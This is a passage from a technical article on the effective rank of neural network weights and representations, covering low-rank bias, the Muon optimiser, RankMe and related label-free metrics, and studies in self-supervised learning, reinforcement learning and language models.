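2. The average of the squared strengths is at least their geometric mean, which is σ^(2/N). The direction therefore adds at least N · σ^(2/N) to the penalty, and exactly that much if all the strengths are equal.
3. For the whole product, the smallest possible penalty is N times the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/N.

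The table compares a matrix that has one singular value of 2 with a matrix that has four singular values of 1. Both have the same sum of squared singular values, but their effective ranks are 1 and 4.

| Layers N | Penalty for 2, 0, 0, 0 | Penalty for 1, 1, 1, 1 | Cost of a singular value of 0.01, relative to one of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 12 | 4.6% |
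| 4 | 5.7 | 16 | 10% |
| 10 | 11.5 | 40 | 40% |

In a deep product, a weak direction adds almost as much to the penalty as a strong one, so removing it greatly reduces the penalty while changing the output only slightly. However, the penalty also falls when the whole matrix shrinks, so it cannot substitute for the effective rank.

Garrod and colleagues found that classifiers trained with cross-entropy behave similarly without weight decay. As the class scores of such a network keep growing, its weights approach the direction of a solution, or at least a stationary point, of the problem of finding the smallest sum of squared weights for which every correct score exceeds the others by at least 1. The sum in step 3 therefore matters here too. They proved that the most symmetric arrangement of the classes, which has the highest rank, is not the best solution to this problem for three matrices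 with at least six classes, or for four or more matrices with at least four classes. The symmetric arrangement remains a local optimum, and in earlier studies with an explicit penalty, training kept finding it unless the penalty was large.

The size of the starting weights affects which solution training reaches. For a special starting point that keeps the singular directions fixed, Garrod and colleagues showed that the symmetric arrangement is stable only when the sum of the singular values of the score matrix exceeds

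(L − 1)/(L + 1) × (K − 1)

where K is the number of classes and L + 1 the number of matrices. With 16 classes the threshold is 0 for L = 1, 5 for L = 2 and 7.5 for L = 3. Below it, larger singular values pull ahead of smaller ones. A network with small starting weights spends longer below the threshold and is more likely to have lost some directions by the time it crosses it.

Their simulations supported this. With 16 classes and small initial weights, the average effective rank fell from 15 at L = 1 to about 4 at large L, the lowest value possible in this setting. At L = 3, larger initial weights led to a higher final effective rank. They use Roy and Vetterli's definition of effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy.

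### Whether a lower effective rank helps

Huh and colleagues tried to use the bias to improve image classifiers. They replaced each layer's weight matrix with a product of several matrices, with no nonlinearity between them. The network can represent the same functions as before, but it trains like a deeper one. Their base network had four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, and two fully connected layers. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

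| Change to the base network | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| Two matrices per layer | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| Four matrices per layer | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| Eight matrices per layer | 88.0 | 61.5 |
| Penalty on the effective rank | 86.9 | 57.2 |
| Penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Two matrices per layer and the penalty on absolute sizes | 89.7 | 63.3 |

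The gains shrank in deeper networks. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, using two matrices per layer raised the accuracy of AlexNet (8 layers) from 57.3% to 59.1%, of ResNet10 from 62.8% to 63.7% and of ResNet18 from 67.3% to 67.7%. Networks with 34 or more layers did not improve. For the CIFAR table, Huh and colleagues reported the best test accuracy reached during training, so its numbers are all somewhat optimistic.

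If a low effective rank caused the better accuracy, penalising the effective rank directly should have helped, but it added 0.0 and 0.2 points, within the variation between runs. Penalties on the nuclear norm and the stable rank helped a little more, though less than the extra matrices did. Huh and colleagues suggest that an explicit penalty can't imitate the combined bias of the architecture and gradient descent. Alternatively, the extra matrices may help for some other reason, such as faster training, and the lower rank may be a side effect.

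The best effective rank also depends on the task. In least-squares problems with 32×32 targets, Huh and colleagues found that deeper networks generalised better when the target had rank 4, while shallower networks generalised better when it had rank 30. When they added fixed noise to the training outputs of a rank-24 target, deep networks did better on clean test data because, unlike shallow ones, they could not fit the noise.

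Very deep networks can fail to fit the training data. Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks of up to about 60 layers, 64 units wide, to imitate linear functions of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks reached zero training loss. The loss of deep networks grew with both depth and the rank of the target, even though Huh and colleagues tried ten learning rates and trained for 24,000 passes through the data. They take this as evidence for the low-rank bias but don't rule out a failure of optimisation. These explanations are hard to separate because a random ReLU network of that depth maps all inputs to nearly identical representations, which by itself makes training difficult.

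Garrod and colleagues found the opposite relation between rank and accuracy in classifiers. They attached a ReLU network of one to eight layers to a ResNet-20, an image classifier, and trained it without a penalty on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The effective rank of the average class scores was about 9 with one layer. It fell as they added layers, more so on MNIST, and generally rose with width. Across 45 MNIST models, a lower effective rank tended to go with lower accuracy on new data.

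The two results are consistent. With ten classes, an effective rank well below 9 means that some classes have moved closer together. In the least-squares problems with low-rank targets, the extra directions carried only errors. A falling effective rank is a good sign if it is approaching what the task needs and a bad sign if it is already below that. Garrod and colleagues point out that an untrained network can have a high effective rank and still generalise poorly.

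### Low-rank changes to the weights

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, studied which parts of a weight matrix change during training. They trained six fully connected networks on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 4 classes. In the three with smooth activation functions (ELU, GELU and SiLU), 24 of the first layer's 32 singular directions hardly changed. In the networks with ReLU and two of its variants, which have a kink at zero, the same directions changed noticeably more.

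For a simplified two-layer network in which only the first layer learns, they proved that nearly all the change in that layer's weights happens in a fixed subspace, determined by the starting weights and the first gradient. The subspace's dimension is twice the number of classes, or 8 in this example. In experiments, the same pattern appeared in deeper networks and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, Adam and Muon.

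They measured subspaces, and the effective rank of the trained weights could easily fail to show the pattern. Suppose all 32 singular values start at 0.1 and training raises 8 of them to 1. The change has effective rank 8, but the trained matrix has an effective rank of 17.7 at γ = 1 and 9.4 at γ = 2. Subtracting the starting weights before computing the effective rank gives a better measure of how many directions training used.

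### Muon and the spectra of weights

The optimiser Muon acts directly on the spectrum of each update. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) describes how it works.

1. Keep a running sum of recent gradients, the momentum matrix M.
2. Write M as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and replace it with UVᵀ. This sets every nonzero singular value to 1.
3. Subtract a multiple of the result from the weights.

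Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual choice for language models, rescale each entry of the update separately, without using the update's singular directions.

A full decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then applies a polynomial five times, each time changing every singular value x to 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. Singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 become 1.01, 1.13, 0.68 and 0.68. The effective rank of the update rises from 3.36 to 3.90, close to the maximum of 4.

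Liu and colleagues trained Moonlight, a language model with 16 billion parameters, using Muon, and an otherwise identical model using AdamW. They computed the entropy of both models' weight matrices at γ = 2. At every checkpoint up to 1.2 trillion training tokens, the average entropy in each of the six groups of matrices was higher with Muon. At the last of these checkpoints, over 90% of the individual matrices had higher entropy with Muon.

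They divided the entropy by log n, where n is the number of singular values, and did not exponentiate it. A value h on this scale corresponds to an effective rank of n^h. For a matrix with 2,048 singular values, raising h from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the effective rank from about 955 to about 1,399, an increase of 46%. With 64 singular values, the same change in h raises it by only 23%. They found the largest gap in h in the router, the part of the model that assigns words to its 64 expert sub-networks. Because the router has few singular values, its relative gap in effective rank may be smaller than that of larger matrices with smaller gaps in h.

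Moonlight also beat the AdamW model on 10 of 11 benchmarks at that checkpoint, scoring 37.2 against 29.3 on the programming test HumanEval, for example. In tests on smaller models, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the computation. We can't tell whether the flatter spectra contributed to these results, because Muon also changes how fast the model learns, and there was only one large model per optimiser. Muon has spread since then, and *MeqMuon* (2026) lists the Muon settings for two later models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4.

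Muon spreads its updates over all directions, but Xu and colleagues saw it change the weights mostly in a small subspace. The approximation probably explains part of this. The polynomial multiplies a very small singular value by about 3.44 in each of five rounds, or about 485 in total. A direction with a hundred-thousandth of the total size therefore ends up at about 0.005, still far below the others.

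Flat updates also don't guarantee flat weights. If Muon takes 10,000 steps of equal size, always with the same sign along one direction and with random signs along another, the weights will move 10,000 step lengths along the first direction but only about 100 along the second. This fits Li's analysis that Muon lets a few directions of a weight matrix become too dominant. Liu and colleagues found higher entropy with Muon than with AdamW, but weights can be more even than AdamW's and still be far from even.

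## Judging the spread of learned representations

Developers often have to judge a network's representations before they have labels for the task, and sometimes before they know what the task will be. The effective rank can be computed without labels, so researchers have used it to choose training settings for image models, to compare language models, and to compare the layers of one model. It worked well in some of these comparisons and failed in others. Some studies treat a high value as good and others treat a low value as good, mostly because they measure different things for different purposes.

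### What spread means

The effective rank of a centred data matrix measures how evenly the items vary along its principal directions, which are straight lines. A few artificial data sets show that it doesn't count clusters, curved dimensions or useful features.

| Data set | What differs between items | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly around a circle | one angle θ | 2 |
| Points (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ) | one angle θ | 100 |
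| 1,000 one-hot vectors, uncentred | one label | 1,000 |
| Ten tight clusters along a line | one of ten clusters | about 1 |
| Ten tight clusters, all equally far apart | one of ten clusters | about 9 |
| Random noise in 100 dimensions, many rows | nothing useful | about 100 |

The second data set is a closed curve that bends equally through all 100 directions, although one number is enough to give a position on it. The 1,000 one-hot vectors each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so they encode only which label each row has. Centring them lowers the effective rank to 999. The two sets of ten clusters contain the same information about cluster membership, yet their effective ranks differ by a factor of nine.

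### Dimensional collapse

Researchers worry about low effective rank mainly in self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabeled data.

1. Make two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours.
2. Run both copies through an encoder and then through a small extra network, the projector.
3. Change the weights so that the projector's outputs for the two copies become more alike.
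4. After training, discard the projector and use the encoder's outputs as representations.

Step 3 alone has a useless solution in which the network maps every image to the same vector. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR avoid it by also pushing the outputs for different images apart. VICReg adds penalties on the outputs as a whole.

Dimensional collapse is a milder failure, in which the output vectors differ between images but occupy only a few of the available directions. One of VICReg's penalties applies when an output's standard deviation falls below 1, which rules out mapping every image to one vector. But if a projector has 2,048 outputs that are all copies of the first, each can still have a standard deviation of 1, so this penalty can be zero while the effective rank is 1. To prevent this, VICReg also penalizes the covariances between different outputs.

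*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tracked the effective rank during training, averaged over five random starts. It stayed low in runs that only pulled matching outputs together. A contrastive term raised it but didn't keep it stable, while an explicit penalty kept it in a steady range. The penalty failed in one combination of losses, where another term pulled more strongly towards collapse.

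### Choosing training settings with RankMe

Garrido and colleagues proposed choosing between training runs by the effective rank of the projector's outputs, a measure they called RankMe. It uses γ = 1 without centring, and they computed it on 25,600 of the training images.

They trained 110 image models with five methods: SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of these, and DINO, which groups images into clusters. Every model used a ResNet-50 encoder with 2,048 outputs and trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They then tuned one setting at a time, such as the learning rate, the weight decay, the weight of one term in the loss, or the temperature, which controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. For each setting, they picked the value that gave the highest effective rank, or the first to reach it if several tied.

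They compared this rule with α-ReQ and with choosing by accuracy on labelled ImageNet images. α-ReQ, another label-free measure, fits a power law to the variances sorted from largest to smallest, and an exponent near 1 is considered best. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy, in percent, of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's outputs.

| Setting tuned | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α-ReQ |
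|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance penalty | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6 | 68.2 | 59.5 |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 68.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.4 | 72.4 | 66.2 |

Across all nine tuned settings, choices made with RankMe were on average 0.4 points worse than those made with labels. The gap was sometimes larger on other data sets. For example, tuning VICReg's covariance penalty with RankMe gave 51.1% accuracy at recognising car models, compared with 55.7% when tuning with ImageNet labels.

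RankMe is most useful when the training data have no labels. To simulate this case, Garrido and colleagues trained models on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. Choosing VICReg's covariance penalty by RankMe gave an accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 37.0% using the species labels and 35.6% using ImageNet labels. Choosing SimCLR's temperature by RankMe gave an accuracy 1.5 points lower than using either set of labels.

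In this experiment the projector had 8,192 outputs, and some effective ranks exceeded 2,048, the dimension of the encoder's output. This is possible because a nonlinear projector can map a 2,048-dimensional space to outputs that span more than 2,048 linear dimensions, just as the closed curve in the first table spans 100. Garrido and colleagues capped these values at 2,048.

### Why a higher rank should help

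Garrido and colleagues start from the ordinary rank. A linear classifier multiplies the representations by a matrix, which can't raise their rank, so a low rank limits which labels the classifier can fit. They also cite a 1965 theorem by Cover. If N points lie in general position in R dimensions and N = 2R, a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two classes in exactly half of all possible splits. For 200 points, the theorem gives 100 dimensions. With 50 dimensions almost no split is separable, and with 150 almost every split is.

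The argument applies less well to the effective rank. Converting one of four equal perpendicular columns from metres to centimetres lowers the effective rank from 4 to 1.18, but a linear classifier can still fit everything it could before by giving the long column a smaller weight. In practice, weak directions are probably harder to use, since classifiers train for a limited time and often with a penalty on large weights. Among the models in the study, the effective rank also had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of singular values above about 0.26% of the largest.

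The theorem also covers only how well a classifier fits its training data. To connect that fit to useful representations, Garrido and colleagues checked three further assumptions: that better training accuracy goes with better test accuracy, that better projector outputs go with better encoder outputs, and that a model with a higher effective rank on ImageNet also has a higher one on other data. All three held in their experiments. The third held with correlations above 0.99, though less clearly for car photographs.

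The RankMe paper recommends the measure only for comparing runs of the same method, because other differences between methods also affect accuracy. It describes high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and a few degenerate runs with full rank performed badly. A model's effective rank was about half as large on other data sets as on ImageNet, so values from different data sets are not comparable.

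### Independent tests on image models

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested RankMe and six other measures on 260 image models. They computed the measures on the encoders' outputs, unlike in the original use, because public models rarely come with their projectors. For six data sets, they trained a linear classifier on each model's outputs and computed the rank correlation between each measure and the classifier's accuracy.

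RankMe's correlations were only 0.09 to 0.46 for all the models together. They were much stronger within a single family of architectures, such as ResNets or vision transformers. Of 24 combinations of family and data set, 23 gave a significant positive correlation, most above 0.6.

Model size may explain much of this, as it may for word and text embeddings, because the larger models in a family usually have more dimensions and higher accuracy. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of dimensions, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive and eight were significantly negative. This division may overcorrect, so comparing models with the same number of dimensions would be a better test.

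RankMe's correlations were also inconsistent for the 32 self-supervised models, the kind it was designed for, and were significant on only two of the six data sets. The stable rank of the centred data had significant correlations, between 0.37 and 0.89, on all six. This measure differs from RankMe both in centring the data and in the weight it gives to weak directions, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

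The intrinsic dimension was the most reliable measure overall, and lower values went with higher accuracy. Among ResNets, however, the correlation was significant on only two of the six data sets. The measure estimates how many numbers are needed to locate a point on a curved surface, using each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On a surface with d dimensions, the second distance is more than twice the first with probability 1/2^d, so the two distances tend to be closer to equal when d is large. A representation can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high effective rank. For example, the closed curve in the first table has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an effective rank of 100.

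Tests in other fields are less detailed. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compared four ways of pretraining an encoder for detecting disease in brain scans, and the encoders' order by effective rank did not match their order by detection score. In speech, *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) notes that an earlier study of a version of RankMe adapted to audio found a good correlation with downstream performance but did not check whether the training loss predicted performance equally well.

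### A rising effective rank in a declining encoder

Natural images make it hard to tell whether an encoder has lost information, because nobody knows exactly what it should encode. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, avoided this problem by generating images from three known factors. Two set the shape of a pattern, and the third, energy, mainly set its overall intensity. Kakati trained small encoders on these images with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method, and at each saved checkpoint fit a linear regression to predict the three factors from the encoder's 96 outputs. The score was R², the share of a factor's variation that the regression explains, averaged over the factors.

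In nine of ten runs the score rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Over the same period the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Kakati examined 13 declining runs more closely, including some with a wider projector. RankMe rose in all 13 between a checkpoint before the fall and the end of training, and in 11 of them after subtracting the average representation. Picking the checkpoint with the highest RankMe gave an R² a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint, the same shortfall as taking the last checkpoint.

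Each of these encoders lost one combination of the three factors and kept the others readable. If the lost combination occupies a single direction, losing it lowers the effective rank by at most 1, and a more even spread over the other directions can easily raise it by more than that. Here the average representation was the strongest direction, and the fall in its share of the total during training explains part of the rise in effective rank.

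A masked autoencoder, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of the same images, showed no decline. The decline also disappeared when the two copies of each image had only partly related shapes instead of identical ones. All the evidence comes from one image generator and small encoders, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Kakati also cites an opposite case from Thilak and colleagues, in which another self-supervised model's effective rank peaked early and then fell, while its best accuracy came far from that peak.

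### The dispute in reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. Many methods train a value network, which predicts future reward, on targets computed partly from the network's own earlier predictions. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues reported that the features in the network's second-to-last layer lose rank as this training continues, and that performance falls with it. They attributed the loss of rank to the self-generated targets and found that penalising it improved results.

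Gulcehre and colleagues re-examined the link between effective rank and performance in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), using Atari games, three-dimensional navigation tasks and simpler test problems. The link appeared only in restricted settings and disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely. They found that self-generated targets alone could not explain the loss of rank, and they identified several other factors that could have produced a misleading association between rank and performance.

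Both papers use a 99% threshold count instead of the entropy, so their results are only indirect evidence about Roy and Vetterli's measure. The count and the effective rank can also fall when no feature has disappeared. With 100 singular values of 1, the count is 99 and the effective rank is 100. If one of them grows to 10,000, the count becomes 1 and the effective rank about 1.1, although the other 99 are unchanged. This could happen in a value network whose predictions keep growing.

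### Language models before and after training

Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-eRank*, treat a fall in effective rank as progress. They suppose that an untrained language model represents the words of a text in a disordered way, and that training removes redundant directions. Their measure compares effective rank before and after training.

1. Run a text through an untrained model and take the last layer's representation of every token.
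2. Subtract the average of these representations and scale each result to length one.
3. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which amounts to γ = 2 on the data.
4. Average the entropies over all the texts and exponentiate.
5. Repeat this with the trained model and subtract its result from that of the untrained model.

A larger difference, or Diff-eRank, means that training removed more directions. The experiments covered three families of language models: OPT, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, Cerebras-GPT, with 111 million to 13 billion, and OpenELM, with 270 million to 3 billion. On the same set of texts, the Diff-eRank of OPT rose steadily from 54 for the smallest model to 90 for the largest. The table shows some results for the other two families, with each model's average accuracy on two tests of common sense.

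| Model | Diff-eRank | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, 111 million | 42.5 | 54.1 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 1.3 billion | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 13 billion | 77.8 | 70.6 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 114.8 | 61.8 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | 119.4 | 71.9 |

Diff-eRank rises with accuracy within a model family, but this relationship does not hold across families. The smallest OpenELM model has a much higher Diff-eRank than the largest Cerebras-GPT model but is less accurate.

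Wei and colleagues show these trends side by side and don't report correlation coefficients. In their results for all seven Cerebras-GPT models, the rank correlation between Diff-eRank and accuracy is 1, but ranking the models by size gives the same order, so Diff-eRank adds no information about which model is more accurate. Among the five OPT models, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, did not rise steadily with size. The rank correlation with accuracy there is 0.9 for Diff-eRank and 0.7 for size, but five models are too few to establish that Diff-eRank tracks accuracy better than size does.

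Part of the trend may come from the untrained models. If the representations of 200 tokens were independent random vectors, their effective rank at γ = 2 would be about 176 in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest OPT model, and about 196 in 5,120 dimensions, the width of the largest. The wider model would then have a higher Diff-eRank even if both trained models ended at the same effective rank. Reporting the untrained and trained values separately would show how much of the trend comes from the untrained models.

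The trend also depends on the layer. In OPT's first layer, Diff-eRank fell from 73 for the smallest model to 42 for the largest, and in the middle layer it fell and then rose. Only the last layer showed the steady increase. Wei and colleagues also continued training one OPT model. Its Diff-eRank rose from 2.140 to 2.161, then fell to 2.156 when the model began to overfit. Its accuracy also rose and then fell, from 33.2% to 34.0% to 33.6%, but the changes in both measures were tiny.

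Some researchers also use the effective rank to evaluate models that process both images and text. They compute it for the model's representations of images, of text and of the two together, then divide the average of the three values by the largest. They interpret a score near 1 as good alignment between images and text. However, the score compares only amounts of spread. Images and text could each have an effective rank of 50 in completely separate sets of directions, which would hardly count as alignment.

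### Comparing the layers of one model

Most people who use a language model's representations take them from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the output of every layer in several kinds of model on 32 tasks, including classifying texts, clustering them and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

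To explain this, they computed the entropy of the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which is the logarithm of the effective rank at γ = 2 without centring. One version, prompt entropy, measures how widely the tokens of one text spread. The other, dataset entropy, measures how widely the average vectors of many texts spread.

In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, prompt entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, and more so in larger models. The dip comes mainly from the residual connections and deepens during training, while the earliest layers settle quickly. BERT, which sees the whole text at once, keeps a high entropy throughout, and Mamba, a state-space model, has a flatter profile than Pythia's.

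In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, layers with lower entropy tended to do better on the tasks. Other measures predicted performance better, including the curvature of the path from token to token and two measures that compare altered copies of the same text. Correlations across the layers of one model are weak evidence, because a model has few layers and neighbouring ones resemble each other.

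In four of five image models, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. The exception was AIM, which is trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its entropy dipped in the middle layers, where its accuracy peaked. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-item prediction causes the dip, though the five models differ in other ways too.

A theorem in their preprint wrongly gives the exponential of their entropy as an upper bound on the effective rank. It is a lower bound, because raising γ from 1 to 2 never increases the result. Their proof scales the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each set sums to one, then treats the eigenvalues as the squares of the singular values, which is no longer true after scaling. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, because they computed the entropy directly.

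### Why some studies want a high value and others a low one

Part of the conflict arises because the measures use different rows in the matrix. RankMe uses one row per image, while Diff-eRank and prompt entropy use one row per token of a single text. Suppose a language model gives every token in a text the same vector, which represents the text's topic, and 1,000 texts have perpendicular topic vectors. The tokens of each text then have an effective rank of 1 without centring, while the 1,000 texts together have an effective rank of 1,000. A low value within texts is therefore compatible with a high value across them, and this combination would be ideal for finding texts on a given topic.

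How widely representations should spread also depends on what they are for. Training a classifier for long enough often leads to neural collapse, in which all the training images of a class end up at nearly the same point. A network that sorts photographs into ten animal species would then have representations with a centred effective rank of about 9, which is enough for that task. The same representations would be little use for telling dog breeds apart, because all the dogs would be at nearly the same point. An encoder meant for unknown future tasks should preserve such differences, even though the extra directions add nothing to the original task. Consistent with this, three of the four encoders in the brain scan study concentrated their variation in fewer directions after being trained to detect Alzheimer's disease.

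The separability that Cover's theorem describes can also be a drawback, because representations that let a classifier fit almost any labels for 200 points also let it fit wrong ones. This probably does little harm with 100,000 labelled examples, but with 200, a narrower representation may give better results on new data.

A low value is not always better, even for a single known task. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* that neural collapse does not consistently go with better results on new data. In their example, they wrote the correct answer into the first ten pixels of each training image of a handwritten digit and a random answer into each test image. A fully trained network relied on ten features of those pixels and did badly on the test. A network in which only the last layer learned kept using many features of the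 whole image and did better.

Nam and colleagues also found a case where accuracy improved as features spanned fewer directions. A small transformer learned arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers start again at 0 after 96. It fitted its training examples early but got only 5.2% of new ones right. Later in training, its accuracy on new examples rose to 99.8%, while its features moved much closer to spanning only the directions that its outputs needed. The researchers measured this with their own score instead of the effective rank. The score compares the features before the last layer with the outputs after it, so unlike the spectrum alone, it can distinguish needed directions from surplus ones.

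Some papers don't address whether a high effective rank reflects information or noise. In *OpticalRec*, a method that represents shop products by combining their pictures and descriptions, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) interpret low effective ranks as collapse and high ones as a richer spread of information. A very low value would be a problem, because a recommendation system has to distinguish tens of thousands of products. But noise would also raise the value, as it does for word embeddings.

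### Using the measure in practice

Effective ranks are safest to compare between models with the same width, when they are computed from the same data at the same layer. The training method, γ, the centring and the number of rows should match too.

A sudden fall in effective rank during training is a good reason to investigate, but with some methods the value fluctuates anyway. *Far from the Crowd* (2026) tracked the effective rank of encoders trained on satellite images. With the usual training data, the masked autoencoder's value swung widely from epoch to epoch. An alarm threshold therefore has to account for how much the value normally varies, judging by earlier runs of the same method. When the value falls, the singular values show whether the weaker directions have shrunk or one direction has grown.

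A steady or rising effective rank doesn't rule out a problem, so the final check should use labels. A linear classifier or regression trained on a small labelled set is usually enough, and it is worth running on several saved checkpoints, including early ones, because the best encoder may not be the last. If the training data have no labels, those from a related data set can help, though less reliably, as ImageNet's did in the iNaturalist experiment.
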